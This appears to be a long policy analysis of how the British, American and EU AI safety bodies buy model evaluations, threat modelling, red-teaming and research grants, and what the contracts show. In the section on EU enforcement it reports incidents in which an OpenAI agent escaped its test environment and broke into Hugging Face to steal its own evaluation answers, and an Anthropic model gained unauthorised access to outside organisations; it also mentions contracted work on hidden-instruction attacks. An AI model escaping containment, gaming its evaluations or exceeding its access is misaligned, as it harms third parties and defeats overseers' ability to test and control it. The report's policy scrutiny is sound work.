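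Two groups of 100 would be slightly larger than the 82 per group in the earlier example. Prolific supplies the people and a way to contact them, and the institute presumably designs the studies and analyses the results, which is a sensible division of work. Four hours is enough to test whether a model helps someone plan or troubleshoot a procedure, but not whether they could carry out a long one in a laboratory. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would.

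Other work is harder to define beforehand, because a contract can't list attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The institute paid the security firm Pattern Labs almost £460,000 to invent new attacks on AI models, such as hidden instructions that make a model ignore its safeguards, and defences against them. PublicTechnology reported that the first of the six months was for agreeing on methods and precise requirements. After that, Pattern Labs had to deliver material continuously and meet an institute researcher every week. Weekly meetings let the researcher notice if the quality of the work drops, but they take time away from the researcher's own research.

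In November 2024 DSIT paid the London company Faculty £298,630 for four and a half months of threat modelling, the kind of work an institute has most reason to keep in-house. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) describes the task as enriching the institute's threat models and its classifications of attacks and safeguards. This wording suggests that the institute already had its own versions and wanted additions, which is much less worrying than asking a firm to start from nothing. But only a comparison of the drafts from before and after the contract would show how much Faculty contributed to the thinking.

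### American agreements and orders

American agencies often buy in two stages, first settling terms with one or more suppliers and later placing orders as needs arise. An order for a particular piece of work is called a task order, and is much like a British call-off. The first stage may be a basic ordering agreement, which, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, suits a buyer that does not yet know what it will need, how much, or at what price.

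In April 2025 NIST announced that it wanted several such agreements for testing models' chemical and biological abilities. In *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), NIST promised full and open competition under simplified rules for commercial services. It needed special approvals under the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme before it could sign. It signed on 14 August, about four and a half months after the first announcement.

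NIST chose five very different suppliers:

- Battelle, a large nonprofit that does research for government
- Deloitte, the consultancy
- Frontier Design Group, a firm in Alexandria, Virginia
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit
- Signature Science, a scientific consulting firm

Once the agreements were in place, NIST could order work without negotiating the basic terms again, and it placed an order with SecureBio in October. The agreements will hinder competition later, because a better firm that appears the following year will not have one, and ordering from one of the five will be easier.

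The agreements began with a base year, from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026, and NIST could extend them one year at a time for up to four more years. It set a combined ceiling of $3 million for all five firms over the full five years. Split evenly, that would be $120,000 per firm per year, or about one scientist's salary. Federal Compass lists the same $3 million under SecureBio's agreement alone, so adding up the five firms' entries could mistakenly give a total of $15 million.

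A ceiling limits what an agency may order but does not oblige it to order anything. Federal Compass lists only one order under SecureBio's agreement, for $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. Signature Science (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had also been selected, and described the uplift studies and red-teaming it could offer. Selection made the firm eligible for orders, but the announcement does not show that it had received any.

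Ceilings can be even less informative for other standing contracts. NIH, the American medical research agency, issues task orders under one kind of contract that guarantees a supplier $250 and allows up to $100 million.

It is unclear whether NIST extended the chemical and biological agreements when the base year ended in August 2026. There is no known public notice of an extension, but that is only weak evidence that they lapsed, because agencies can extend a contract by amending it without announcing the change. If the agreements did lapse, the American centre lost a quick way to bring in chemists and biologists at about the time its careers page showed that it was not hiring any.

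In September 2025, NIST used a task order under an existing contract to buy tests of frontier models' cyber abilities from Analygence, a small firm in Maryland. HigherGov lists the order at up to $2.1 million over one year, with $813,700 committed at first. NIST got only two bids, partly because only small businesses that already held the contract could compete.

Another firm's contract under the same standing arrangement had a ceiling of $125 million, according to HigherGov. With almost half of the five years gone, NIST had committed only about $4.1 million, or 3% of that ceiling.

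Analygence's order pays for hours of labour instead of setting a fixed price. A contractor on these terms has less reason to save money by lowering quality than the one in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model. But it gains nothing by finishing early, and NIST needs someone who can tell whether the hours were useful.

Before it starts a competition, NIST sometimes asks firms whether they could do the work. In March 2025 it gave them ten days to show that they could build tests of models' skill in software engineering and AI research. NIST (2025) wanted firms that had assessed frontier models before and had technical staff with three to five years' experience in AI. This kept out general consultants with no record in the field, but it also favoured the few organisations that had worked with frontier models early. The notice did not commit NIST to anything, so it should not count as a purchase.

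### Renting computers for open models

In February 2026 NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The American centre had to assess these models for national security risks and needed somewhere to run them. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), NIST asked for hosts that could make a new model available within a few business days of its release and handle sudden increases in use. The hosts also needed a checklist for confirming that each model was working correctly, and could not keep the centre's data.

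Hosting is one of the easier services to buy, because many companies already sell it and the institute still makes all the judgements about risk. The checklist matters because a model that the host has set up badly may reason less well or fail to use its tools, and the centre would then underestimate what the model can do. The rule on data matters too, because the centre's questions would lose much of their value if they leaked.

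NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026, but no award has come to light. NIST says the centre has still tested open-weight models, evaluating the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later completing an assessment of GLM-5.2. The centre may have signed a contract with little publicity, or used computers it already had access to.

### What procurement records cannot show

Some gaps in the records are clerical. DSIT entered the price as the title of both FutureHouse's and Prolific's contracts, so a search of titles for "evaluation" or "uplift" would miss them. SaferAI's contract is titled "Justification", and its marking criteria give 100 to technical quality and 100 to price. Price is the only criterion listed for FutureHouse's contract, even though FutureHouse had no competitor. Officials may therefore have entered the criteria in some notices just to complete the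 form.

Notices can also come too late to help competitors. DSIT published the one for the cyber ranges in June 2025, eight weeks after the contract was due to end. In October 2024 it hired a company called Smarter Society to run a fund that would buy evaluations from others, and it published that notice almost a year later. DSIT (2025) put the contract at £2.3 million and said the aim was to "massively increase" the number of tests the institute had. The notice names Smarter Society but not the organisations that wrote the tests, and it does not make clear how much of the £2.3 million was for them.

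Even a complete contract notice would not show whether the supplier's work was good. DSIT and NIST publish what a supplier promised and what they agreed to pay, but not normally which deliverables the institute rejected or how often it used the rest. The best available substitute for this information is a published evaluation that relied on a contractor's work, but few of these evaluations name the contractor.

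The cyber ranges come closest. DSIT recorded the supplier as "SpecOpsInc", with an address in Seattle. This is almost certainly the security company SpecterOps. On the company's page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, UK AISI thanks SpecterOps for designing and building ranges that were "foundational" to its research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps uses the institute's own words to advertise, including to AI developers.

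In 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

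In its post, the institute writes that "we built" the range and does not mention SpecterOps. It refers readers to a recent paper for details, probably the research for which it thanked the company. If so, the contract produced a test that was still hard enough a year later to separate the best models from the rest. That is good evidence that the work was useful, but it is only one contract, and a contract that produced nothing usable would not have left a similar public record.

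The institute acknowledges in its post that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Ghanem had said that evading detection was probably the first ability he would want to check, which requires a network with realistic monitoring. DSIT's summary of the contract does not mention defences, so the institute may have chosen to leave them until later, but the public records do not rule out that the supplier failed to deliver them.

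It is harder still to find out whether a purchase changed a decision. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, which was already good advice before the test. Ministers may have received more specific advice in private. The institute sometimes publicly credits smaller pieces of work. For example, it said it had funded the research group Epoch AI to study researchers' predictions about automating AI research, but this does not show what officials did with the study.

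DSIT and NIST could fill part of this gap with little effort by publishing a page at the end of each contract. It would say whether the institute accepted the work, how often it had used the work, and whether it would hire the supplier again. They could leave out anything secret about the tests. Other institutes would then have some idea of which suppliers to trust, which they cannot learn from the size of a contract.

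## Buying help to enforce the law: the EU AI Office

When UK AISI buys a poor test, the main danger is bad advice to ministers. The EU AI Office may also have to defend a test it bought against the company whose model failed it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

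A company facing a fine of that size will look for every weakness in the evidence. If the evidence includes a test the office bought, the company's lawyers can ask who wrote it, whether the contractor ran it properly, and whether the contractor also works for a rival. Contractors for the British and American institutes have mostly had to satisfy only the institutes themselves.

### Articles 89, 92 and 93

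Article 89 of the Act lets the office monitor whether companies follow the rules. It also lets businesses that build products on another company's model lodge complaints. The office can request documents from companies under Article 91.

Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was not enough. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from a model's advanced capabilities and could do widespread damage to health, safety, security or basic rights.

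Under *Article 92*, the European Commission must state its reasons, set a deadline and name the fines for refusing when it requests access to a model. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand to learn about its internal tests and safeguards.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding.

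The European Commission can act before it has a full case. It set out its procedures in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the law, the Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. A contractor's quick result could matter a great deal at that stage, when nobody has had much time to check it.

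### A €9 million tender

The Commission began buying help a year before it could use these powers. In July 2025 it invited bids for a package of work called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". Bids were due by 25 August, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

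The tender has six parts, called lots, and an organisation could bid for as few as one. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total value as €9,080,000. The value of each lot comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by someone who helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The post is not an official source, but its six figures add up to the total.

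| Lot | Value | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Not known |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Probably METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader not known; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
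| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

The Commission offered these sums when it invited bids, so the signed contracts may be worth less. Even at full value the tender is modest, since DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities is worth more than half the total for all six lots.

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its subcontractors are GovAI, which works on threat modelling; Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN threats; and EquiStamp, which builds evaluations.

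The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028 with the Dutch research organisation TNO, several smaller firms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models.

The evidence that METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI won the loss-of-control lot is weaker. The winners of the cyber and software lots are not yet known. This gap matters because cyber is the largest lot and most of the incidents in 2026 involved cyber.

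According to the forum post, EU tenders on AI usually go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork but not the subject. That did not happen with the CBRN lot. The post's advice that organisations with fewer than 15 people should bid with a partner may help explain why small specialist groups formed consortia.

The specialists have worked for government AI institutes before. SecureBio (2026) called the work its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American centre. SaferAI had reviewed UK AISI's risk assessment methods a few months earlier. SecureBio can build on what it learned in the United States, but if it has overlooked a way of misusing a model, the AI Office and the American centre may both overlook it.

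### From workshops to private tests

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists similar tasks for the five risk lots. The contractors first hold threat-modelling workshops with the office. A workshop might cover how an untrained group could grow a virus. The contractors also propose thresholds, the test results at which the office should start to worry.

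The contractors then build new tests that are private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a report template for assessing risk, and brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards. The office can order more complex work, such as red-teaming or an uplift study, if it needs it.

The sixth lot is for software, cloud computing support and methods for testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by operating a web browser. The AI Office is buying testing software, whereas UK AISI's engineers built their own and gave it away.

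The workshops deserve the most suspicion. Threat modelling is the work that an institute has most reason to keep, and a threshold could help decide which companies the Commission pursues. In the office's favour, its own staff take part, and Commission guidance already names four main systemic risks, which The Next Web lists as biological attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation. The contractors are therefore filling in detail, not telling the office what to worry about. (Sociotechnical risks are not among the four, so the Commission may find it harder to build a case on Technopolis's results.)

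The office's influence on the details depends on the expertise of the staff who attend. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, or about seven for each of the five risk lots if they did nothing else. The office can set a threshold itself if one of those seven knows enough to argue about it with a virologist, but otherwise it will probably accept whatever the contractor proposes.

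### How far the CBRN money goes

The CBRN lot is worth up to €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year. An equal split among six organisations would give each €100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher.

The actual split is not public, but it is almost certainly unequal. If the leader took €250,000 a year, the other two full members €130,000 each, and each subcontractor €30,000, the average would still be €100,000, but each subcontractor would supply less than four months of one researcher's time a year.

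The cost of the work will also vary from year to year. The laboratory uplift study in the earlier example needed 164 volunteers. At €2,000 per volunteer (an invented figure), the study would use €328,000, more than half of the lot's budget for a year. The office could perhaps afford one such study during the contract, but hardly one for every new model. Red-teaming and computer-based tests fit the budget much better.

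The average also leaves out other income. FAR.AI will earn something from the manipulation lot, and EquiStamp probably will from the loss-of-control lot. Both may have other funding for closely related research, in which case the Commission benefits from work it didn't pay for. A low price saves taxpayers money, but it gives the office less influence over what its contractors prioritize.

### Contractors and independent experts

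The winners of the tender are support contractors who build tools, advise the office and test models when asked. Under Article 92(2), the Commission can also appoint a person or body as an independent expert to carry out an official evaluation on its behalf. Winning a lot in the tender does not by itself give an organisation this role.

The difference is clearest when the office needs to compel access. FAR.AI could presumably try a new test on a model that is already on sale, as any customer could. But if the Commission ordered a company to give access to an unreleased model and wanted FAR.AI to run the official evaluation, it would probably have to appoint FAR.AI as an independent expert first. The two roles are harder to tell apart because the tender covers red-teaming and uplift studies, which could involve the same laboratory work as an official evaluation.

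Article 4 of the 2026 regulation gives the Commission several ways to find independent experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, with its selection criteria, and appoint people who respond. It can also turn the responses into a standing list and appoint people from it later without another selection. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a call. Finally, it can buy evaluations through the EU's normal procurement procedures.

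A standing list is probably the best way to get help quickly, because procurement is too slow for a model that is about to come out. Bidding for the safety tender closed in late August 2025, and Technopolis held its first meeting with the office the following January. But the quality of a list depends on who applies, and somebody has to keep it up to date in a field that changes every few months.

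The Commission can also use the scientific panel quickly. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics. They serve renewable two-year terms, with no more than three members from any country. They could design an evaluation well or judge someone else's. But they serve in a personal capacity and do not bring a cyber range or a biology laboratory, so the Commission will still need organisations for large evaluations.

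Another drawback of using panel members is that the panel can issue the alert that leads to an evaluation, and Article 4 does not stop the Commission from appointing the members who raised the alert to check whether they were right. The roles also overlap in practice, since Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, is on the panel. Article 3 of the regulation sets the independence conditions that the Commission would have to apply in such a case.

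The office has added some expertise of its own by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

Under the code of practice, AI developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models and must send the office any resulting reports. The office can then have its own contractors check this work instead of testing everything from the beginning.

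The European Commission acknowledged in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It plans to propose criteria for the evaluators that developers use, and to support a European evaluation centre from 2027. The centre would help companies follow the code and give the AI Office a European source of tests, but it would not certify models.

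This is the closest the EU comes to a regulatory market. Government would decide which evaluators are qualified, and companies would choose one and presumably pay it. But the evaluator could not give the company orders, and the Commission would still decide whether the company had broken the law.

### How a purchased test could become evidence

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can see most of the file unredacted if they agree to keep it confidential. These specialists would therefore check a contractor's report for faults.

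Suppose a contractor reports that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the result that UK AISI published for Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate would run from about 7% to 65%, so the company could argue that the test shows very little. If the model had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would be about 21% to 40%, and the result would be much easier to defend. The company could also object that the contractor tested a version with weaker safeguards than the one on sale, or that a real network would have had defenders.

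The standard procedure and report template in the tender could prevent some of these disputes by setting the number of attempts, the model version, the tools the model may use and the threshold for concern before anyone sees a result. This may be more useful to the AI Office than another set of test questions.

Keeping tests secret is harder. A private test loses some of its value each time outsiders read it, and the company's experts may need to read it to respond to the findings. The experts must not share it with the company, and the company has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. Even with these protections, the office might be wise to replace a test after using it in a case.

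The company's right to reply improves only some of the evidence. A company has every reason to challenge a finding that its model is dangerous, but it will not complain if a contractor tested too little and found nothing. As the discussion of contracts showed, careless testing usually makes models look safer than they are, so the office's own experts have to catch these mistakes.

### The access that the Commission can demand

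A contractor's skill is of little use without a model to test. Article 2 of the regulation therefore gives the Commission broad rights of access. Its request has to specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Within those limits, the Commission can ask for:

- access through a programming interface, the connection that paying customers' software uses
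- the source code, and the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training)
- the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working
- any other access that the company's own employees have

A tester can ask a model 10,000 questions through an interface, but the company's filters may block the dangerous ones. With the weights, a tester can retrain the model to stop refusing and see what it can do. This matters if thieves might steal the weights, or if users often find ways around the safeguards.

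The regulation also deals with less obvious ways of obstructing a test. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity, so a company can't comply by providing a connection too slow to use. It can also make the company turn off logs that would record what the testers do. DSIT was also worried about logs when it bought its cyber ranges, but it could only tell its supplier to avoid models that kept logs.

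It is unclear how far these rights would survive a court challenge. Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. A company that refused to hand over its weights might argue that the regulation goes further than the Act, but it would risk a fine from the Commission for refusing access.

### The dispute over Mythos

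The office and its evaluators needed access to models before they had the power to demand it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, and the Commission had to negotiate for access.

By 11 May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Anthropic had also declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. A Commission spokesperson promised that once the Commission's powers began in August, it would get access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European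 Commission access to new model*.

That month, 30 members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access. In June Anthropic agreed in principle. But the American government placed export controls on the company's advanced models for a time, so Anthropic may not have been responsible for the whole delay.

The Next Web reported in late July that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to obtain some frontier models, including Mythos. The office had been paying for outside expertise since the start of the year. The obstacle was access to the models rather than a lack of skill, and a larger budget for contractors would not have removed it.

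ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The agency was testing it by 10 September, as AFP reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of release.

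The dates are not entirely certain, because Euronews (2026) had reported in July that ENISA already had restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected partners. The report may have referred to an earlier version of the model, or to an agreement that Anthropic had not yet carried out.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* seems too generous in presenting the tests as an early example of the AI Act at work. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and both companies gave it access voluntarily, much as they do with the British and American institutes. It is also unclear which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic provided, and one with extra safeguards could give very different results.

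The new powers may still have helped. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they began, and a company has more reason to agree to a request that the Commission could soon turn into an order. But Anthropic had agreed in principle before the powers took effect, so the timing is only weak evidence that they helped.

The Commission also promised a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how European organisations should get access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It is mostly for organisations that want to use the models for cyber defence, such as power grid operators, and it will not impose new duties on AI developers. For its own evaluations, the office will have to rely on Article 92 or developers' goodwill.

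### Questions, but no known evaluation

The office first used its new powers to ask for information. On 24 August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

It then focused on two sets of incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to its own evaluation. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had decided that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026),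 which summarises a Euronews article.

In a further request in November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations of both companies could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which cites Bloomberg.

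By then, the office had given no public sign of starting an Article 92 evaluation. It may have started one without saying so, since Article 92 does not require an announcement. Or it may be waiting, because before it can evaluate a model for compliance, it must show that the information it requested was insufficient. It may be using its rounds of questions to show this. It could investigate a systemic risk without this step.

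Another reason for caution is that the Act may not cover the incidents, a doubt Euronews raised in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The OpenAI agent escaped during a test, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A contractor can show that a model tends to break out of its test environment, but can't settle whether the law applied when it did.

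The Commission may not need to buy an evaluation to punish these incidents, so the first European fine could come without one. Server logs and company emails would show what happened at Hugging Face better than a new test would, and the Commission can open proceedings based on documents. An evaluation would be more useful for predicting whether the models are likely to do it again.

Some critics want the office to go further. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to *How the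 EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026).

The tender's winners could do some of this checking, as they have had most of a year to build their tests. The Commission wants the tests kept private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how good they are, and the first independent scrutiny may come from a company trying to avoid a fine.

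## Funding research through grants

UK AISI could order a cyber range because its engineers knew what a good one would contain. Nobody can yet describe a reliable method for keeping a very capable model under human control, so the institute cannot put one out to tender. It can instead offer grants for work on the problem and choose among researchers' proposals.

Grants are also useful when an institute doesn't know who the experts are. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, an FAQ for applicants to its first programme, AISI said it wanted ideas from academics, civil society and entrepreneurs, including groups it knew little about or had underestimated. A procurement competition may also attract unknown firms, but they can only bid for work the buyer has already thought of.

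The funder of a grant has even less control over quality than the buyer of a test. It can't specify the result, so it has to pick good researchers and hope that other scientists will find the mistakes in what they publish. Researchers who care about their reputation have a reason to be careful, which a contractor paid a fixed price may lack. But academic reputation comes from interesting papers, which are not always the ones a government needs.

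### The British programmes

UK AISI has run three grant programmes, and has hired a company to run a separate fund for evaluations.

| Programme | Money | Size of award | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Over 100 in the first three months | Not known |
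| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 | 60 |
| Evaluation sourcing fund | £2.3 million contract to administer it | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants opened in October 2024 to fund research on protecting the parts of society that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, rather than on making the models safer. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the whole scheme at £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase, enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000. AISI planned to use the results to choose larger projects for a second phase.

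AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the 20 grant winners. Their subjects include AI in judicial decisions, privacy and smart glasses, and the behaviour of AI agents in telecoms networks. One winner was the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, so a little of the money went to building expertise inside government.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, for research on problems such as AI misuse, cyberattacks and weak safeguards. Raywood, a cybersecurity journalist, put its total at £5 million, enough for 25 of the largest grants or 100 of the smallest. At the launch, the UK government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025). No list or number of awards has been found, and outsiders can't judge what the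 fund achieved until AISI publishes one.

The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, is much larger. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. That is an average of about £450,000 each, although the total may include computing credits as well as cash. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winning projects are in eight countries.

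The Alignment Project's first round of grants is large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's first round is worth about three times as much, though the grants may last up to two years. The round is still less than half of the £59 million that ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, set aside for one AI safety programme.

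The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in summer 2026. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who hires someone on an 18-month grant needs to know whether more money will follow, so one large round may do less to build a field than several smaller ones at regular intervals.

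The evaluation sourcing fund differs from the other grant programmes because AISI wanted a product. Smarter Society won the £2.3 million contract to run it. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, an entry on a site that tracks public contracts, describes the contract as being for the fund's administration. The figure probably also includes money for the people who wrote the tests, since it is more than half of what the first phase of the Systemic grants paid out for research.

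In November 2024, a few weeks after hiring Smarter Society, AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and for software that helps models act as agents. The bounty may have come from the sourcing fund, but no known public document connects them. A bounty suits this kind of work because the institute doesn't need to know in advance which dangerous ability someone will find a way to measure, and it can try out the test before paying.

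Other countries' institutes have put money into the British programme. The Canadian institute and its partner CIFAR backed the Alignment Project from the start, and Australia's institute joined in February 2026. Joining is probably cheaper for a small institute than running its own competition, because UK AISI finds the reviewers and does the paperwork. The disadvantage is that Britain sets most of the priorities.

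### From the call to the award

For the Alignment Project, UK AISI first published a list of research questions. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute's staff wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. They sorted the questions by discipline so that an economist or mathematician new to the subject could find a suitable one. Applicants could also propose research outside the list.

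Applicants then had six weeks to send a proposal. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it.

Specialists at the institute, called research sponsors, reviewed these short proposals and helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel so they couldn't argue for proposals they had helped write.

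This separation matters less than it seems to because the institute's own staff had already rejected most applicants. They removed about 700 of the 800 proposals in the first stage, some presumably for failing basic eligibility checks, while the panel and board together removed 41. The staff therefore had more influence over the final list than the independent reviewers did.

For the Systemic grants, more than 150 outside reviewers, recruited by the government's research funding bodies, cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist. AISI chose the 20 winners based on the panel's recommendations and its own objectives. The organisers had reserved the right to pick some of the shortlist at random, which can be a reasonable way to choose between proposals that reviewers rate equally.

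Each method probably suited its subject. UK AISI has a team that works on alignment, so its staff could recognise promising alignment proposals. It had less reason to employ people who know about courtrooms, telecoms and heavy industry, and would have been unwise to sift proposals in those fields without outside help.

The Alignment Project's grants fund some research that a procurement officer would be unlikely to think of commissioning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they are studying how designers could shape a system's behaviour by controlling what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training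 will produce.

### What a grantee owes the institute

AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the project's funding as neither an unrestricted gift nor a contract. Grantees sign a funding agreement that sets milestones and deliverables, usually without negotiating its terms. They typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor and write a final report, which the institute checks against the agreed outcomes. If grantees can't finish the work and don't have a good reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

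A grant's paperwork looks a lot like a contract's, but the researchers propose the milestones themselves, and the institute should not expect a particular answer. A grantee who shows that a promising alignment method doesn't work has done what the institute paid for, while a contractor that delivers a cyber range that doesn't work has failed.

Alignment Project grantees own their results, but the funders get a permanent free licence to use them anywhere and to pass that right on to others. Grantees should usually be able to publish, but AISI said it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and who was funding it. The Systemic grants required more openness, as grantees had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and release any software as open source.

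Payment terms can determine who applies. The Challenge Fund at first paid grantees only after they finished their projects. After applicants complained, AISI switched to paying each month for the previous month's work. Under the old terms, a small nonprofit with a six-month, £120,000 project would have had to cover the full amount until the project ended. Under the new terms, it has to cover only about £20,000 at a time. The Alignment Project also pays monthly, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

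Some of the rules fit badly with the aim of building a field. The Alignment Project pays PhD students for work on a project but doesn't pay for training, because AISI expects teams to have the skills they need already. AISI also recommended that the projects it funded directly last only four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. The shorter period may reflect the government's financial year, which ends in March. Applicants pointed out that it is hard to recruit a good researcher for such a short job, and AISI agreed to let them allow time for hiring.

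Companies can also apply to the Alignment Project, but instead of a grant they may receive investment from private funders in exchange for shares. That gives them a different incentive, because investors will want something they can sell.

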